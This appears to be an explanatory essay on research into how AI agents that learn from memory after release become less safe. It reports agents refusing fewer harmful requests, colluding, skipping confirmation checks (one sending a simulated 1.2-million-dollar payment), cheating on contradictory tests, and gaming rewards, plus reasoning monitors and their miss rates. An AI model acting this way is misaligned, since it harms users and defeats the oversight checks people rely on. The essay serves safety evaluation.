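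After five rounds of easy problems, the agents used the tool less on hard ones too. Their weights stayed fixed, and only the history in their context changed. A Qwen3-4B model that the researchers had trained to use the tool used it 17.2% of the time, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell from 58.6% to 47.1%. The agents had applied a lesson that made sense for easy problems to hard ones, but they hadn't become more willing to do harm.

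In another experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%; otherwise it shrank by 20%. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion rose over three rounds, even among models trained to avoid it. When six or eight were needed, early failures drove collusion down, often to almost nothing. Experience pushed the agents towards the more profitable choice, which was sometimes the one their training had encouraged.

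The game is also a weak test of ethics. In the example Han and colleagues give, the agents discuss whether to share or withhold information, and successful collusion harms nobody. In a separate bargaining game, a model trained to stick to its assigned role did so for all six rounds, while its untrained version and GPT-4.1-mini drifted. So the paper's claim that experience easily overrides training holds in only some of its tests.

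### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

An agent's refusal rate on harmful requests is a more direct measure of its willingness to do harm. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software repairs and summarise its strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these summaries, but only 54.4% with them in its context. The share of harmful requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the summaries, it neither refused nor completed the remaining quarter.

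The researchers also tested other kinds of update, and tried a simple remedy for each:

| What changed | Model | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of software repairs | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of past clients | Average of several models | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Order of steps in a coding task | Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
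| Weights, after training on self-made problems | Absolute-Zero-7B | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

The remedy for both kinds of memory was to remind the agent that memories are for reference only and that it must decide for itself. In the third row, the software had improved its coding results by generating three answers and picking one. It tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could be the most dangerous one if the request was harmful, so the remedy was an instruction to consider safety when choosing. The remedy for the weights was a short round of safety training. Every remedy helped, but none restored the original behaviour.

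These results aren't equally strong. The researchers wrote the memories of past clients by hand, so the second row shows that models follow a bad precedent, but not that they would pick one up by themselves. The researchers also found that agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This shows that agents write insecure tools, but not that learning caused the problem, because the researchers didn't compare them with agents that started fresh.

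In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with memories drawn only from harmless web and household tasks. With these memories, every model carried out a larger share of harmful requests on all three safety tests. On BrowserART, a test of web agents, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

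A second experiment ruled out the longer context as the cause. GPT-4o's rate on the same test was 51% with memories and 38% with extra instructions of the same length instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent learns from records of completed tasks how to proceed but not when to stop.

But some of the rise came from greater ability. In some cases that went from safe to unsafe, the memories had mainly fixed the format of the agent's commands. Without them, the agent had been failing to carry out the harmful request rather than refusing it. This accounted for 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks, but only 5% for GPT-4o on web tasks.

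Adding records of refusals to the memory largely prevented the rise, but it also made the agents too cautious, so they completed fewer harmless tasks.

### When permission spreads

A user can also teach an agent a dangerous habit with a reasonable request. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. The software then loaded that note into a new session with a far more serious task. One agent sent a simulated payment run of 1.2 million dollars to an unverified account.

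Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped the check in 66 to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35 to 58%. The habit of skipping checks carried over from coding to everyday tasks, and the agents also skipped safety checks that wouldn't have involved the user.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways unchecked learning can weaken an agent's safety behaviour. The agent may write a note that is broader than what the user said, such as "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions." It may also apply an accurate record too widely. A model classified 93% of 599 notes as broader than the original instruction. When the agents got the original conversation instead of a note, their rates of unsafe action were usually lower but still between 10% and 60%, so better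 note-taking would solve only part of the problem.

This apparent change in willingness could be a factual error. The agent may still be disposed to do what the user allows but be wrong about what that is. The result for the user is the same, but the remedy may differ. An agent that has misjudged its permission needs a clearer limit, which would not be enough for an agent that ignores a limit it already understands.

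A habit that is legitimate in one task can also lead to cheating in another. The same researchers had agents repair out-of-date software tests, where changing the test was the right fix. They then gave the agents coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. With notes from the earlier repairs, Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while the notes barely affected Claude Fable 5.

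In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) searched for cases where learning made a simulated personal assistant behave unsafely. The agents, built on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, could update their instructions, memory procedures or tools. In the final tests, agents that had learned from earlier tasks behaved unsafely 43.9% of the time, while otherwise identical agents that hadn't learned never did.

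That contrast arises largely because the search looked for tests that the non-learning agent passed and the learning agent failed. Across all 3,435 tests tried during the search, the failure rates were 32.2% with learning and 24.3% without. Even this gap may be too large, because the software kept rewriting the tests to bring out the learning agent's failures. The learning agents also completed more of the final tasks (47.2% against 35.7%), so a developer might keep the updates.

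### What a test before release can show

Developers usually test a model's safety before they release it. Let $A_0$ be the agent they test, $A_K$ the same agent after $K$ updates, and $J(A)$ the share of tasks that agent $A$ handles safely. The test estimates $J(A_0)$, but users deal with $A_K$. Das and colleagues define the problem as

$$J(A_K) < J(A_0)$$

A test result stays relevant for as long as the agent's tasks resemble the test, provided the agent never changes. An agent that learns after the test may no longer be the system that was tested. If each customer's agent keeps its own notes, there are soon as many different systems as customers.

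Before release, developers can choose what a model learns from, but afterwards that depends largely on which tasks users bring and which behaviour they reward. To predict the effects of this later learning, testers would have to simulate months of accumulated memories convincingly. Some developers remove dangerous information from training data, but an agent that learns after release could come across it again. If many agents share a memory store, a bad lesson learned by one can reach the rest.

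The refund agent supports this argument, because it would have passed a test at round 50. Regular retesting caught the change, but small tests can miss rare habits. If an agent misbehaves on 5% of queries, a ten-query test will miss it about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$).

Developers can still get some idea before release of how later learning might affect a model by giving it notes like those it might write in use and seeing how it reacts, as Liang and colleagues did. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 suggests that such tests could identify models that are less easily misled. The tests can't cover every note an agent might write, or every combination of notes.

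### Reading, testing and resetting

Written memory is easier to undo than a change to the weights, because people can delete it. In the tests with memories of past clients, none of the models behaved unsafely without the memories. If the weights haven't changed, deleting the memories should restore the agent that the developer tested, though it would also remove the useful lessons.

People can also read the notes, but they may not recognise a dangerous one. "Do not ask for confirmation" is obviously risky, but "a refund earns a good rating" could seem as harmless as a line from a market-research report. Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note looked didn't consistently predict how unsafely the agent would act on it.

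Another option is to monitor the agent's reasoning for signs that it is about to do something unsafe. A monitor that Das and colleagues built for Kimi K2.5 caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from updated instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from updated tools, which can do damage even when the agent's reasoning for calling them looks harmless.

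Testing updates before adopting them also helps, but it can make agents miss useful ones. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the share of harmful updates that agents adopted from 12.4% to 6.2%. However, agents then missed 16.5% of useful improvements, compared with none before. The tests also have to measure the right thing, because the refund note would pass any test that scored the agent by its customers' ratings.

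Learning after release can also remove faults, whereas an agent that never changes will repeat an unsafe mistake until its developer replaces it. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes agents that update their skills with safety as an explicit goal. These skills include dealing with malicious instructions hidden in the material the agents read. The updates mainly helped agents finish the user's task after spotting such an instruction, instead of giving up as they had before. They also made agents slightly more likely to stop early out of caution.

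### From the laboratory to deployed agents

Most of these experiments used invented users and situations designed to go wrong. In Liang and colleagues' study, the software always loaded the misleading note, and every later task contained a hidden problem. Sonnet's failure rate of 66 to 81% applies to those conditions and doesn't measure how often a real user's tasks would go wrong.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, came closer to ordinary use by testing 16 models in two existing personal-agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. A simulated user made a questionable claim in one chat, and the researchers then asked neutral questions in a new one. Agents relied on the claim in 68.1% of cases when they had saved it and 35.6% when they hadn't. The agents may have saved the claims they found most convincing, which would exaggerate the effect of saving.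 But in a separate test with one model, a strong instruction not to save claims lowered the failure rate to that of runs with no saved note, so the notes probably caused some of the failures.

The failure rate also depended heavily on the model and the software. GPT-5.5 failed 71% of the time in Hermes-Agent and 53% in OpenClaw, while the newer GPT-6-Sol failed 15% and 13% of the time, respectively. GLM-5.1 failed 70% of the time in Hermes-Agent but only 21% in OpenClaw. A rate measured with one combination is therefore weak evidence about a product that uses another.

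In one documented case, Cursor's deployed model Composer learned to game its reward and picked up unwanted habits from real users. Those habits made Composer less useful, but that is different from no longer refusing harmful requests or becoming willing to take dangerous actions.

Deployed agents can also have limits that don't depend on what they have learned. If the shop's payment software requires the manager's approval for every refund above 50 dollars, no note can remove that rule, though the agent could still give away many smaller sums. A developer could check whether its agents are becoming less safe by copying their memories at regular intervals, with users' permission, and running the same safety tests on each copy.
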